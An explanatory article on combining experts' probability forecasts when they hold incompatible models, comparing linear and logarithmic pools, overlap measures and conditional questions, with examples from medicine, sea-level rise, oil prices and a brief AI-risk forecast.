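# Pooling the forecasts of experts who hold incompatible models

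## What it means to pool experts' probabilities

Pooling merges several people's probability judgements on the same question into one set of probabilities. Governments, companies and researchers do it when a question matters and the data cannot settle it, such as how hard the ground may shake under a nuclear power station, how long patients will live on a new drug, or how likely advanced AI is to end in human extinction. The rule for merging the judgements is called a pool, and most pools are some kind of average. Averaging works tolerably well when the experts share a model of how the world works but disagree about a number in it. When their models are incompatible, the average can be a value that none of them believes, and the people who rely on it may never learn that the experts had split into groups.

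Analysts ask several experts because no single expert knows the answer. Cooke and Goossens (2008), who compiled a database of expert-judgement studies at TU Delft, point out that analysts consult experts when scientific uncertainty is large enough to affect a decision, and that experts will typically disagree in such cases. Disagreement is therefore normal. Groups of experts also tend to do better than their average member, according to *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* (2023), a paper on predicting how long patients live. However, Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating expert opinion as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

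### From an expert's answers to a distribution

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs as probabilities. It is common in medicine because officials often have to judge a treatment before long trials have finished, or when the disease is too rare to have produced much data. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found expert judgement in 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) holds that all but the authority's most standard assessments need expert probabilities for at least some of their uncertainties.

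The product of an elicitation is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of an expert's belief over the values a quantity might take. Few people can draw such a curve straight out of their heads, so a facilitator builds it from a handful of answers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes how this goes in SHELF, one of the leading protocols:

- The expert writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value, such that a true value outside them would come as a great surprise.
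- The expert names a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below.
- The expert splits each half into two equally likely parts, which gives the quartiles.
- The facilitator fits a smooth curve to the median and quartiles.

For instance, if an expert gives a median of 1 and quartiles of about 0.66 and 1.34, these estimates fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

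The order of the questions matters because it can affect the answers. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had declared themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities to both. In another exercise he asked for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey. The average first answer was about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit people were 95% confident in or one they were "almost sure" of. He admits that this was one small sample, but it supports his preference for building the curve from quartiles, since people do not seem to distinguish well between degrees of near-certainty.

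### Why analysts want a single distribution

Experts often give different probability distributions for the same quantity, but most calculations can use only one. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (Winkler, 1968) is an early description of this problem. A decision maker who knows little about a quantity consults several experts, and must then form a single distribution to use in a formal analysis. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The governor has to decide whether to evacuate the city, and wants one number.

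Often the distribution is one of several inputs to a calculation. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a UK government project on the demand for health services in 2035. The planners wanted the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over. They could calculate it from the rate of such conditions in 2012, the projected size of that age group in 2035 and the percentage change in the rate between the two dates. They had reasonable data for the rate and the population, so they needed experts only for the change. The five experts who attended gave widely varying first answers, but the calculation required a single distribution for the change.

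Instead of pooling, an analyst could run the calculation once per expert and report all the results. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* accepts that keeping the distributions separate is sometimes reasonable, but the approach becomes unmanageable when the larger model has other uncertain inputs. With six disputed inputs and five experts on each, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations if any answer on one input can be combined with any answer on the others.

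Two broad methods reduce several experts' distributions to one. In behavioural aggregation, the experts meet, argue and agree on a joint answer. SHELF works this way, with the group judging what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. In mathematical aggregation, which is pooling proper, the experts' answers stay separate and a formula combines them. This avoids the risk that a senior or loud expert dominates the group, but it also removes the argument that might have changed someone's mind.

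O'Hagan asks of both methods, "Whose probability distribution is this?" He thinks the SHELF distribution belongs, at least notionally, to the imagined observer, whereas the output of a formula is not the belief of any individual. Winkler's way of setting up the problem suggests that the formula's output can belong to the decision maker, if she looks at it and adopts it as her own belief. But she needs a reason to adopt it, which has to come from how the formula treats the experts' answers.

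### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

Every pool gives each expert a weight, which is that expert's share of influence, and the weights sum to one. If there is no reason to favour any expert, each of the *n* experts gets a weight of 1/*n*.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If expert *i* has weight *wᵢ* and gives outcome *x* the probability *pᵢ*(*x*), then

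*p*(*x*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙpₙ*(*x*).

The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. It is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that the results sum to one:

*p*(*x*) = *c* · *p*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ · *p*₂(*x*)^*w*₂ · … · *pₙ*(*x*)^*wₙ*,

where *c* is whatever constant makes the total 100%. For a quantity that varies continuously, the same formulas apply with the height of each expert's curve in place of the probability. The logarithmic formula requires every expert to give every outcome some probability above zero, because a single zero wipes out the product.

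Neyman illustrates the logarithmic pool with two forecasters who predict tomorrow's weather. With equal weights, the two pools come out as follows.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Forecaster 2 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Linear pool | 67.5% | 20.5% | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The linear figures are the averages of each column. The logarithmic figures are the square roots of each column's product (0.671, 0.134 and 0.089) divided by their sum, 0.894. Cloud has a lower probability in the logarithmic pool because forecaster 2 thought it unlikely, and a low probability affects the result more under multiplication than under addition.

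For an event that either happens or does not, the logarithmic pool can be computed more quickly as the geometric mean of the odds. The three hurricane models give odds of 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 7 to 3. The cube root of their product is about 0.44, which is a probability of about 31%. The linear pool gives the governor 35%. The difference probably would not change her mind. Neither figure looks strange with only one yes-or-no event at stake, and strange results require a different sort of disagreement.

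### Disputes over a dose and disputes over a diagnosis

Suppose two doctors agree that a patient has bacterial pneumonia, but one would give 400 mg of an antibiotic and the other would give 600 mg. Their dispute is about parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of a quantity in a model the experts share. The average, 500 mg, may not be the best dose, but it makes sense to both doctors. One would probably call it a bit high and the other a bit low.

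Now suppose that one doctor diagnoses pneumonia and would give 500 mg of an antibiotic, while the other thinks the patient's breathlessness comes from heart failure and would give none. The average dose, 250 mg, is too weak to treat pneumonia and does nothing for heart failure. This disagreement is structural because the doctors differ about which model is right, so the same quantity may play a different part, or none, for each of them.

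Averaging can still work in the second case if the hospital averages the probabilities of the diagnoses instead of the doses. It can put 50% on pneumonia and 50% on heart failure, then look for the best action given that split, which might be a chest X-ray or treatment for both. This keeps both diagnoses in view, whereas nobody who reads an averaged dose of "250 mg" on the chart could work out what either doctor thought.

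Chance variation is the randomness of events themselves, like the roll of a fair die, and is separate from either dispute. Further study does not reduce it, but can reduce lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether a die is loaded.

Both pairs of doctors lack knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk analyses, divides lack of knowledge into parameter uncertainty, model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty, which is doubt about what the analysis has left out. One person can have model uncertainty, as when a doctor wavers between two diagnoses. In a structural disagreement, different people have settled on different models. Completeness uncertainty also matters for pooling, because no weighting of two diagnoses will produce a third that neither doctor thought of.

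The climate researcher David Keith has argued against averaging across rival models. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* (2016), a study of river restoration, suggests that wide differences between experts may reveal distinct schools of thought, and that it may then be best to analyse the consequences of each separately.

### Two camps with one average

A camp is a group of experts who share a model, while another group holds a rival one. In a simple case, camp A believes that a quantity follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and camp B believes that it follows one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A normal distribution has about 95% of its probability within two standard deviations of the mean, so camp A expects a value between 0 and 2, and camp B expects one between 3 and 5.

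With equal weights, the average of the two means is 2.5, which is three standard deviations from each camp's mean. Camp A gives a value above 2.5 about one chance in 740, and camp B gives a value below 2.5 the same chance. The camps disagree on almost everything else about this quantity, but both consider it very unlikely to lie near 2.5.

Unequal weights shift the average but don't necessarily make it more believable. If camp A gets 80% of the weight, the average falls to 1.6, which camp A would find unremarkable but which is 4.8 standard deviations below camp B's mean.

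The camps' means are six standard deviations apart, which should rarely happen when people share both a model and its evidence. Either at least one camp is far too confident, or each relies on something that the other rejects. The figures alone do not prove that the camps hold different models, because two laboratories with the same theory and badly adjusted instruments could report the same pair of curves.

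Critics of pooling make two easily confused complaints about cases like this. The first is that the merged distribution puts belief where no expert does. This applies to the logarithmic pool, which turns the two camps into a single bell curve centred on 2.5. The second is that the summary of the pool hides the two camps. This applies even to the linear pool, whose curve is bimodal, with two separate peaks and a low region between them. An official who receives only "mean 2.5, standard deviation 1.6" will most likely picture one broad hump.

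If the merged distribution is wrong, the analyst needs to use a different pooling rule or not pool the forecasts. If only the summary misleads, she can keep the pool and publish the whole distribution, or each camp's answer alongside the pooled one.

A mean can be useful even if nobody believes it. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, which no die ever shows, but it is the right figure for a gambler who is paid by the spot. Suppose the disputed quantity is the height in metres of the worst flood a town will see this century, and each metre causes £1 million of damage. Someone who gives the camps equal weight should expect £2.5 million of damage, though neither camp does. But a wall 2.5 metres high would be more than twice as high as needed if camp A is right, and too low if camp B is right.

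## Check whether experts differ over a quantity or over a model

Doses of 400 mg and 600 mg alone don't show whether two doctors share a diagnosis. Experts' final distributions alone likewise don't show whether the experts share a model, and an analyst needs to find this out before she picks a pooling rule. She can start by comparing the experts' spread and measuring how far their distributions overlap, since both checks use answers she already has. She then has to ask the experts conditional questions, about what they would say if they knew some further fact. Conditional questions take the most work, but only they can identify what the experts disagree about.

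### Compare the gaps between experts with their own doubts

The variance of a distribution is the square of its standard deviation. In a linear pool, the total variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. If expert *i* has weight *wᵢ*, mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ*, and the pooled mean is *μ*, then

total variance = Σ *wᵢσᵢ*² + Σ *wᵢ*(*μᵢ* − *μ*)².

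The left-hand sum measures how unsure the experts are individually, and the right-hand sum measures how far apart they are. In the example with camps centred on 1 and 4, each camp has a variance of 0.5², or 0.25. Each mean lies 1.5 from the pooled mean of 2.5, which adds 1.5², or 2.25. The total is 2.5, and 90% of it comes from the gap between the camps.

*bayprior* (Penn, 2026), a paper on software for clinical trials, gives an invented example in which two clinicians estimate the percentage of patients who will respond to a cancer drug. One expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the other expects 42%, with a standard deviation of 10. If the two estimates are pooled with equal weight, their variances average 82 and the gap between their means adds 36, so only about 31% of the pooled variance comes from the clinicians' disagreement.

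A high share means that the experts differ by more than their own stated uncertainty would suggest. But the share depends heavily on how confident they are. If both camps kept their theories and means but gave standard deviations of 1.5 instead of 0.5, it would fall from 90% to 50%. Modest experts with incompatible theories can therefore look less divided than overconfident experts who hold the same one.

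### Measure how far the distributions overlap

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two distributions have in common. At each possible value, the analyst multiplies the heights of the two curves and takes the square root, then adds up the results over all values. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no value in common score 0. For two normal distributions the formula is

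BC = √(2*σ*₁*σ*₂ / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)) · exp(−(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / (4(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))).

The two camps have equal standard deviations, so the square root is 1. The exponent is −4.5, which gives a coefficient of about 0.011. The two clinicians' coefficient is about 0.79 if their distributions are roughly normal. Penn treats a coefficient close to 1 as support for pooling, and warns that pooling when it is low may hide a real disagreement that the analyst should report separately.

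There is no obvious score at which to stop pooling. With more than two experts, it probably helps to calculate the coefficient for every pair and look for groups whose forecasts overlap with each other but hardly at all with anyone else's. Such a pattern suggests but does not prove that the experts fall into camps.

### Ask what would change the experts' answers

Both calculations use only the experts' final answers, which can be far apart when the experts share a model or close together when they do not. *The Risk of Sea Level Rise* (Titus and Narayanan, 1996) contains examples of both. Titus and Narayanan asked twenty climate and ice researchers for probability distributions over the numbers in a chain of computer models, including how much the deep water around Antarctica would warm by 2100. Syukuro Manabe's answers implied a 25% chance of more than 1°C, and Stephen Schneider's implied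 an 80% chance. Both expected the water to eventually warm about as much as the planet as a whole. They differed mainly over the lag, which Manabe expected to be 100 to 300 years and Schneider expected to be shorter. Telling them the lag should remove most of the disagreement.

Three other researchers had about the same median as Manabe for 2100, but they reached it by assuming that the water would eventually warm only half as much as the planet, with a lag of 40 years. An analyst who compared only the medians for 2100 would miss that their forecasts for later centuries would differ from Manabe's.

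The problem can be worse with yes-or-no events. Suppose two doctors each give a patient a 10% chance of needing intensive care within a week. They are waiting for a test for bacterial infection, and both think it has a 20% chance of being positive. The analyst asks each doctor for two forecasts, one if the test is positive and one if it is negative.

| | If the test is positive | If the test is negative | Overall |
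|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| Doctor B | 30% | 5% | 10% |

Doctor A is worried about the patient's heart and would be relieved by a positive test, because an infection would explain the breathlessness. Doctor B thinks the heart is healthy and the danger is a severe infection. Before the test, both doctors say 10%. Their distributions overlap completely, the variance between them is zero, and any pool gives 10%. If the hospital records only "10%, both doctors agree", it won't know that a positive test would move Doctor A to 2% and Doctor B to 30%.

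The analyst can also use the table to check the doctors' consistency, because the weighted average of a doctor's conditional answers must equal the overall answer. For doctor B, 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%.

Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in his work on preferences. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some want to leave behind a way of life they see as backward, and are confident the bridge will end it. The others treasure that way of life and are confident the bridge will leave it alone. The two groups cannot both be right about what the bridge will do. Mongin concludes that the international organisation offering to pay for it should give their unanimity no weight.

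He shows that agreement on probabilities can mislead as well. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are white and the rest are black, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball, and then tells an observer how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a black ball will say 95%, because the number is even unless the other person drew a white one, and someone who drew a white ball will say 5%. If both people say 5%, every pool gives 5%, but an observer who knows the rules can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

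In the urn case, the two people share a model and differ only in what they have seen. If they heard each other's answers, both would switch to 100%. Mongin takes the example as a reason to doubt the linear pool, but it counts equally against the logarithmic pool, since both formulas use only the stated probabilities.

To run the check on a real panel, the analyst picks a question that lies between the evidence and the forecast, and asks each expert for a forecast under every answer to it. There are a few possible outcomes:

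- The forecasts come together. The experts then disagree about the intermediate question, so she should pool their probabilities for that question. This happens with the doctors who would give 500 mg and nothing, who agree on the treatment once someone tells them the diagnosis.
- The forecasts stay apart. She tries another intermediate question.
- An expert replies that the question makes no sense or makes no difference. The experts probably hold different models.

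When the forecasts converge, the analyst can tell what the dispute was over from the fact that brought them together. It was over a quantity if that fact was a number in a formula everyone uses, like Manabe's lag, and over a model if it was which mechanism is at work. The analyst can also ask about the models directly. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends elicitation for model structures and assumptions as well as for quantities.

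Conditional questions require the analyst to think of the right intermediate question, and the number of answers grows quickly with each question she adds. The experts also may not enjoy answering them. Titus and Narayanan found their researchers "barely comfortable" with giving probabilities at all, and thirteen of the twenty gave none until someone telephoned them.

### An averaged sea level

James Titus, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a forecast that coastal engineers could use. A study of Charleston, South Carolina, had found that wider drainage pipes were worth the money if the sea had more than a 30% chance of rising a foot in 40 years, but nobody could say whether the chance was that high. Titus and Narayanan built a chain of models from emissions through temperature and ice to sea level, with 35 uncertain coefficients, and ran it 10,000 times. Each run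 combined one researcher's climate numbers, another's Antarctic numbers and a third's polar snowfall numbers, and everyone within a group had equal weight. The pooled forecast was a median rise of 34 cm by 2100 from climate change, with a 1% chance of more than about a metre.

The researchers agreed more on some questions than on others. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Seven of the eight climate reviews put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, though they differed over how likely it was to fall outside that range. Robert Balling, one of the "greenhouse skeptics", put it at 0 to 0.7°C. With the curve shapes that Titus and Narayanan used, the overlap coefficient between Balling's distribution and the most common one is about 0.19. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, in a joint review, were much more confident than the rest that the value lay between 1.5 and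 4.5°C, but the overlap between their distribution and the most common one is still about 0.94.

Balling's disagreement with the other experts was much more like a dispute over a model than over a quantity, although he used the same coefficient as they did, with an unusual value, and accepted the study's other models. Without feedbacks, which are processes such as extra water vapour that strengthen or weaken the initial warming, a doubling of atmospheric CO2 would cause about 1.2°C of warming. Balling's range lies entirely below that figure and the others' ranges lie entirely above it, so his estimate requires feedbacks that weaken the warming overall, while theirs require feedbacks that strengthen it.

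Morgan and Keith's 1995 survey of sixteen climate experts found a more ordinary disagreement about the same quantity, climate sensitivity. Titus and Narayanan report that only two of the experts agreed with Wigley that there was no more than a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. Five put the value that sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding between 4.5 and 6°C, and seven put it above 6°C. The answers vary a lot but don't split into distinct groups, as one would expect from people who disagree about how far to trust the same evidence.

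David Keith objected to the pooled sea-level forecast in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), which appeared in the same journal issue as the forecast. He argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. He also thought analysts may average estimates of a parameter when the experts share a model, but should not average the models themselves.

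The study's numbers support his point about shares. Balling's view got one eighth of the weight because there were eight climate reviews. Titus and Narayanan had deliberately looked for researchers who expected trivial warming, since earlier assessments had left them out. If they had found a second one, the view would have got two ninths of the weight, or 22%, without anyone learning anything new about the climate. Another eighth went to Francis Bretherton, who accepted the distributions in the draft, so that share rested on the analysts' reading of the literature. One model of the Antarctic ice got a probability of 12.5% because Wigley and Raper, in one of the eight reviews, gave it 100% and nobody else used it.

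Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford, who reviewed the study for the journal, had similar complaints and opposed publication unless the pooled results were removed. She wanted to weight models and parameter values instead of people, and she pointed out that adding one more researcher could change the answer. Titus and Narayanan conceded that their results depended on the panel, but replied that anyone who weights a model is implicitly deciding how much to trust the people who believe in it. They also claimed that equal weights are best when every opinion rests on an equal amount of independent information, as when each expert has rolled the same odd-shaped die ten times. Some of their experts did have separate evidence, since Martin Hoffert and David Rind relied on records of past climates and Manabe relied on his own model. But a researcher who accepts someone else's draft adds no independent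 information, so the condition fails for at least part of the panel.

Their stronger argument was against the alternative, which was to report every combination of answers. Most of the researchers had answered only for their own speciality, so this would have meant about two hundred forecasts. Users would probably have averaged them anyway, and badly.

Keith would say this is the wrong lesson. He regarded difficulty in combining opinions as a warning to look for a different kind of analysis. He thought climate analysts too often wrote as if for a benevolent world dictator who wanted one enormous cost-benefit calculation, which needs a combined opinion at every step. That criticism seems less fair to the engineer in Charleston, who does have to choose a pipe, but even she might not need to pool the forecasts. She could check whether the chance of a one-foot rise exceeds 30% under each climate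 researcher's assumptions. If it does under all of them, or under none, the disagreement doesn't affect her choice. Morgan similarly advised in 2014 finding out whether the experts' differences matter to the decision before thinking about combining them.

The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group II* report also cited the pooled forecast without its caveats, giving an 80% probability that sea level would rise 10 to 65 cm by 2100 and a 99th percentile of 104 cm. That range does not show that one of the climate researchers expected hardly any warming from greenhouse gases. Although the combined result was easier to quote, Titus and Narayanan had also published the results for each climate researcher.

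### Which model is right is also uncertain

Defenders of pooling have a good reply to the rule against averaging models. Experts can be unsure which model is right and give each one a probability, as most of the Antarctic experts in the sea-level study did. They divided 100% among rival models, some in which warming hardly speeds up the flow of ice into the sea and others in which the ice sheet becomes unstable. Richard Alley gave some probability to seven models, and Robert Bindschadler gave 60% to one and split the rest among four others. Each of these experts had already weighed the rival models privately, so they did not belong to camps in the strict sense.

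Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, sets out the mathematics, now usually called Bayesian model averaging. If *y* is the quantity to predict and *S*₁ to *Sₘ* are the rival models, then

*p*(*y*) = *p*(*S*₁) · *p*(*y* given *S*₁) + … + *p*(*Sₘ*) · *p*(*y* given *Sₘ*).

This is a linear pool of models instead of experts, weighted by the models' probabilities. Evidence shifts the weights towards the models that predicted it best. The variance again splits into the average variance within the models and the variance between them. Draper recommends reporting the two parts separately, because statisticians usually pick one best model and act as if the variance between models were zero. The formula averages the models' predictions, which avoids the mistake of the doctors' 250 mg compromise.

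Draper divides a model into structural assumptions and parameters, but notes that an analyst can often draw the line in more than one place. In one of his examples, R. A. Fisher had assumed that the differences in height between Darwin's self-fertilised and cross-fertilised plants followed a normal distribution. In 1962, Box and Tiao added a parameter that changes the shape of the distribution smoothly from flat to bell-shaped to sharply peaked, and then averaged over it, which turned a choice between models into uncertainty about a parameter.

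So Keith's rule is too sweeping if it forbids every average over models. But the reply works only if two conditions hold.

One condition for pooling is that the models predict the same quantity. Draper notes that Box and Tiao wanted to estimate the centre of a symmetric curve, and that adding lopsided curves would have caused trouble because the centre would no longer have meant the same thing in every model. Future observations avoid this problem, since the sea will reach some height in 2100 whichever model is right. The correct dose of an antibiotic doesn't meet the condition, because no such dose exists for the doctor who diagnoses heart failure, but the chance that the patient will be alive in a month does. Bojke and colleagues advise eliciting quantities that experts might observe directly, which has the extra benefit that experts with rival models can all estimate them.

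The other condition is that at least one model on the list is adequate for the prediction, because weights cannot supply a missing model. Draper cites Cromwell's rule, under which anything that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Nobody can avoid this by listing every model, because there are too many. Describing all the possible models for just ten yes-or-no observations takes more than a thousand numbers.

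Oil price forecasts show how badly this can go. In 1980, 43 economists and energy experts at a Stanford forum ran ten leading models under twelve scenarios. Their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives a price of about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate that Draper cites, governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

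One of the forum's other scenarios was fairly close to what happened, but anyone who looked only at the reference case was giving it no weight. Draper redid the calculation with the ten models, all twelve scenarios and an allowance for errors in the models' predictions. The standard deviation rose to about $30. Differences between the models and differences between the scenarios each accounted for about 40% of the variance, and prediction error accounted for the remaining 20%. This distribution would have been a much better warning than the original range, but it gave a price of $14 or less only a 1% chance, so the actual outcome still looked very unlikely.

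Some forecasters deal with this by holding back some probability from the whole list. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) describes how the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, did this for warming under high emissions. A set of climate models gave a 90% range of 2.6 to 4.8°C by 2100. The panel knew that the models shared biases, so it called the range merely "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. This allowed up to 24 percentage points of extra probability for outcomes outside the range, an adjustment the panel made by judgement rather than by formula.

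A model can be adequate for predicting one quantity and useless for another. Thompson and colleagues cite a test of paired global and regional models against North American weather from 1980 to 2005. The pair that did best on the summer monsoon in the south-west did worst on summer rain in the north-east. The analyst should therefore estimate the probability that a model is good enough for the prediction at hand, instead of the probability that it is true in general.

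The sea-level study meets the condition about a common quantity, since every model predicted the height of the sea. It is less clear that some combination of its models was adequate, which is the other condition. Titus and Narayanan used a single model of how carbon dioxide builds up in the air, which they admit understated the uncertainty, and they left out events that most scientists considered much less than 1% likely, such as a collapse of the West Antarctic ice for reasons unrelated to warming. Even if some combination was adequate, the mathematics gives no reason to set a model's probability equal to the share of a panel that believes in it. The reply therefore defeats the ban on averaging models, but not the objection to weighting them by the number of experts who believe in each.

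### Two peaks can come from the choice of scale

Some analysts skip the calculations and plot everyone's forecasts, taking two peaks to mean two camps. This can mislead when the forecasts are probabilities, because the number of peaks depends on the scale used for the plot.

Forecasters often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has log-odds of about −4.6 and 99% has about +4.6. Suppose a group's forecasts follow a single bell curve on this scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Then 18% of the forecasts are below 1%, another 18% are above 99%, and only 6.5% are between 40% and 60%. A bar chart of the probabilities with ten bars of equal width would put about a third of the forecasts in each end bar and between 3% and 6% in each of the others. The group would look split into optimists and pessimists, even though its forecasts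 form a single cluster in log-odds.

This happens because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. One unit centred on 50% runs from about 38% to 62%, while one unit up from 1% reaches only 2.7%. The percentage scale therefore spreads out the forecasts in the middle and squashes together the ones at the ends. If the log-odds have a mean of 0, the dip at 50% appears as soon as their standard deviation exceeds √2, or about 1.4. At that point about two thirds of the forecasts are still between 20% and 80%, so the dip doesn't require extreme disagreement.

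Peaks at 0% and 100% on the probability scale are weak evidence of two camps if they vanish in log-odds, and somewhat better evidence if both scales have two humps. Even if the peaks vanish, they may not be an illusion, and log-odds may not be the correct scale, because two real camps would often produce the same chart.

The overlap coefficient does not have this problem, because stretching the scale changes the heights and widths of both curves in ways that cancel out. But it needs a whole distribution from each expert, and people who forecast a one-off event usually give a single percentage. The analyst has to ask them conditional questions instead. If the forecasters at 1% and 99% give similar answers when she asks them to assume the same outcome for some earlier event, they probably disagree about that event. If their answers stay far apart whatever outcome they assume, the two peaks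 probably represent groups with different models.

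## Choose between the linear and the logarithmic pool

An analyst whose experts hold rival models may still need a single distribution, and must then choose a pool. The choice makes little difference when the experts roughly agree. For example, if the estimates of the two clinicians who expected 30% and 42% of patients to respond to a cancer drug follow normal distributions, the linear pool has a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points, and the logarithmic pool has a mean of about 35% and a standard deviation of 8.8. When experts fall into rival camps, the two pools can have little in common except their centre.

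### The two camps under each rule

Camp A expects a value near 1 and camp B expects one near 4, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, the two pools are as follows.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a value from 2 to 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 68% |
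| Height of the curve at 2.5 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.8 |

The linear pool has peaks at 1 and 4, each half as high as the peak of that camp's own forecast. A reader who knows only the pool's mean and standard deviation and assumes a bell curve will put the chance of a value between 2 and 3 at 25%, more than ten times the pool's actual probability.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the heights of the two curves at each value and takes the square root. At 1, camp A's curve has a height of 0.8 and camp B's has a height of about 0.00000001, so the result is about 0.0001. At 2.5, both curves have a height of about 0.009, so the result is also 0.009, or 90 times as much. The pool therefore favours a value that both camps consider very unlikely over camp A's best guess, which camp B considers almost impossible. After rescaling, the pool is a single bell curve centred on 2.5 and as narrow as either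 camp's own. It gives a 0.13% chance to values below 1, although camp A gives them a 50% chance.

Most of this confidence comes from the rescaling. In *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2018) prove that the products never add up to more than 1 before rescaling, so rescaling can only raise the curve. For two experts with equal weights, the total before rescaling is their overlap coefficient. The camps' coefficient is 0.011, so rescaling multiplies the curve by 90. An analyst who reports only the rescaled curve leaves out this coefficient, the only number in the calculation that would show readers that the camps disagree.

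The logarithmic pool also gives more influence to the more confident expert, even when the weights are equal. In *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2018) describe a way to join statistical models that share a quantity, which involves pooling what each model implies about it. They plot the pools for several pairs of normal curves, including one pair with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. With equal weights, the linear pool's mean is 2, but the logarithmic pool's mean works out at 3.2, because the narrower curve falls away faster and dominates the product. In a dispute between camps, the logarithmic pool would favour whichever camp was more sure of itself, whether or not its confidence was justified. Goudie and colleagues warn that their method may mislead when the sources strongly conflict, and advise investigating and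 resolving the conflict before combining anything.

### Averaging the experts' quantiles

An analyst can end up with the same narrow curve without choosing the logarithmic pool. If the experts have given medians and quartiles, it seems natural to average those. Camp A's quartiles are about 0.66 and 1.34, and camp B's are about 3.66 and 4.34. The averages are 2.16 and 2.84, around a median of 2.5, which describes the same bell curve as the logarithmic pool. The averaged distribution gives a 50% chance to the range between these quartiles, although each camp gives it only 1%. The linear pool's quartiles are 1 and 4.

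*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* shows that the height of the averaged curve at its median is the harmonic mean of the heights of the experts' curves at their own medians, and that the same holds for every other quantile. (The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals.) The averaged curve's height at 2.5 therefore depends on the height of camp A's curve at 1 and camp B's at 4, and not on the height of either camp's curve at 2.5.

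According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, with a lower variance. For the two camps, the variance falls from 2.5 to 0.25, because quantile averaging removes all the variance that came from the gap between them. That could be an improvement if the experts shared a model and differed only through random errors, but here the gap is the main thing the official needs to know about.

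Averaging quantiles matches the logarithmic pool only when the camps are equally confident. For the pair with means of 0 and 4, it gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so the more confident source doesn't dominate, but the resulting distribution still has a single peak.

### When the linear pool has two peaks

The linear pool of two camps' forecasts can have a single peak. If the camps have equal weight and give normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the pool has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves therefore bend downwards at the midpoint, and their sum peaks there. If the means are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, and the sum dips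 there. If one camp has a smaller weight, the means must be further apart for its peak to appear.

The two camps' forecasts are centred at 1 and 4, six standard deviations apart, so the linear pool has a deep dip between them. If the standard deviations had been 1.5 instead of 0.5, the centres would have been two standard deviations apart, and the pool would have had a single flat-topped peak. A single peak therefore doesn't show that the experts share a model, because they might hold rival models that make vague predictions.

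### One percentage for a yes-or-no event

When experts forecast a yes-or-no event, the pool is a single number, so it can't show how their forecasts were split, whichever rule is used. In a study of existential catastrophe from AI, one group gave the event a 0.12% chance and another gave it 20%. The linear pool averages these probabilities and gives 10%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which is about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%.

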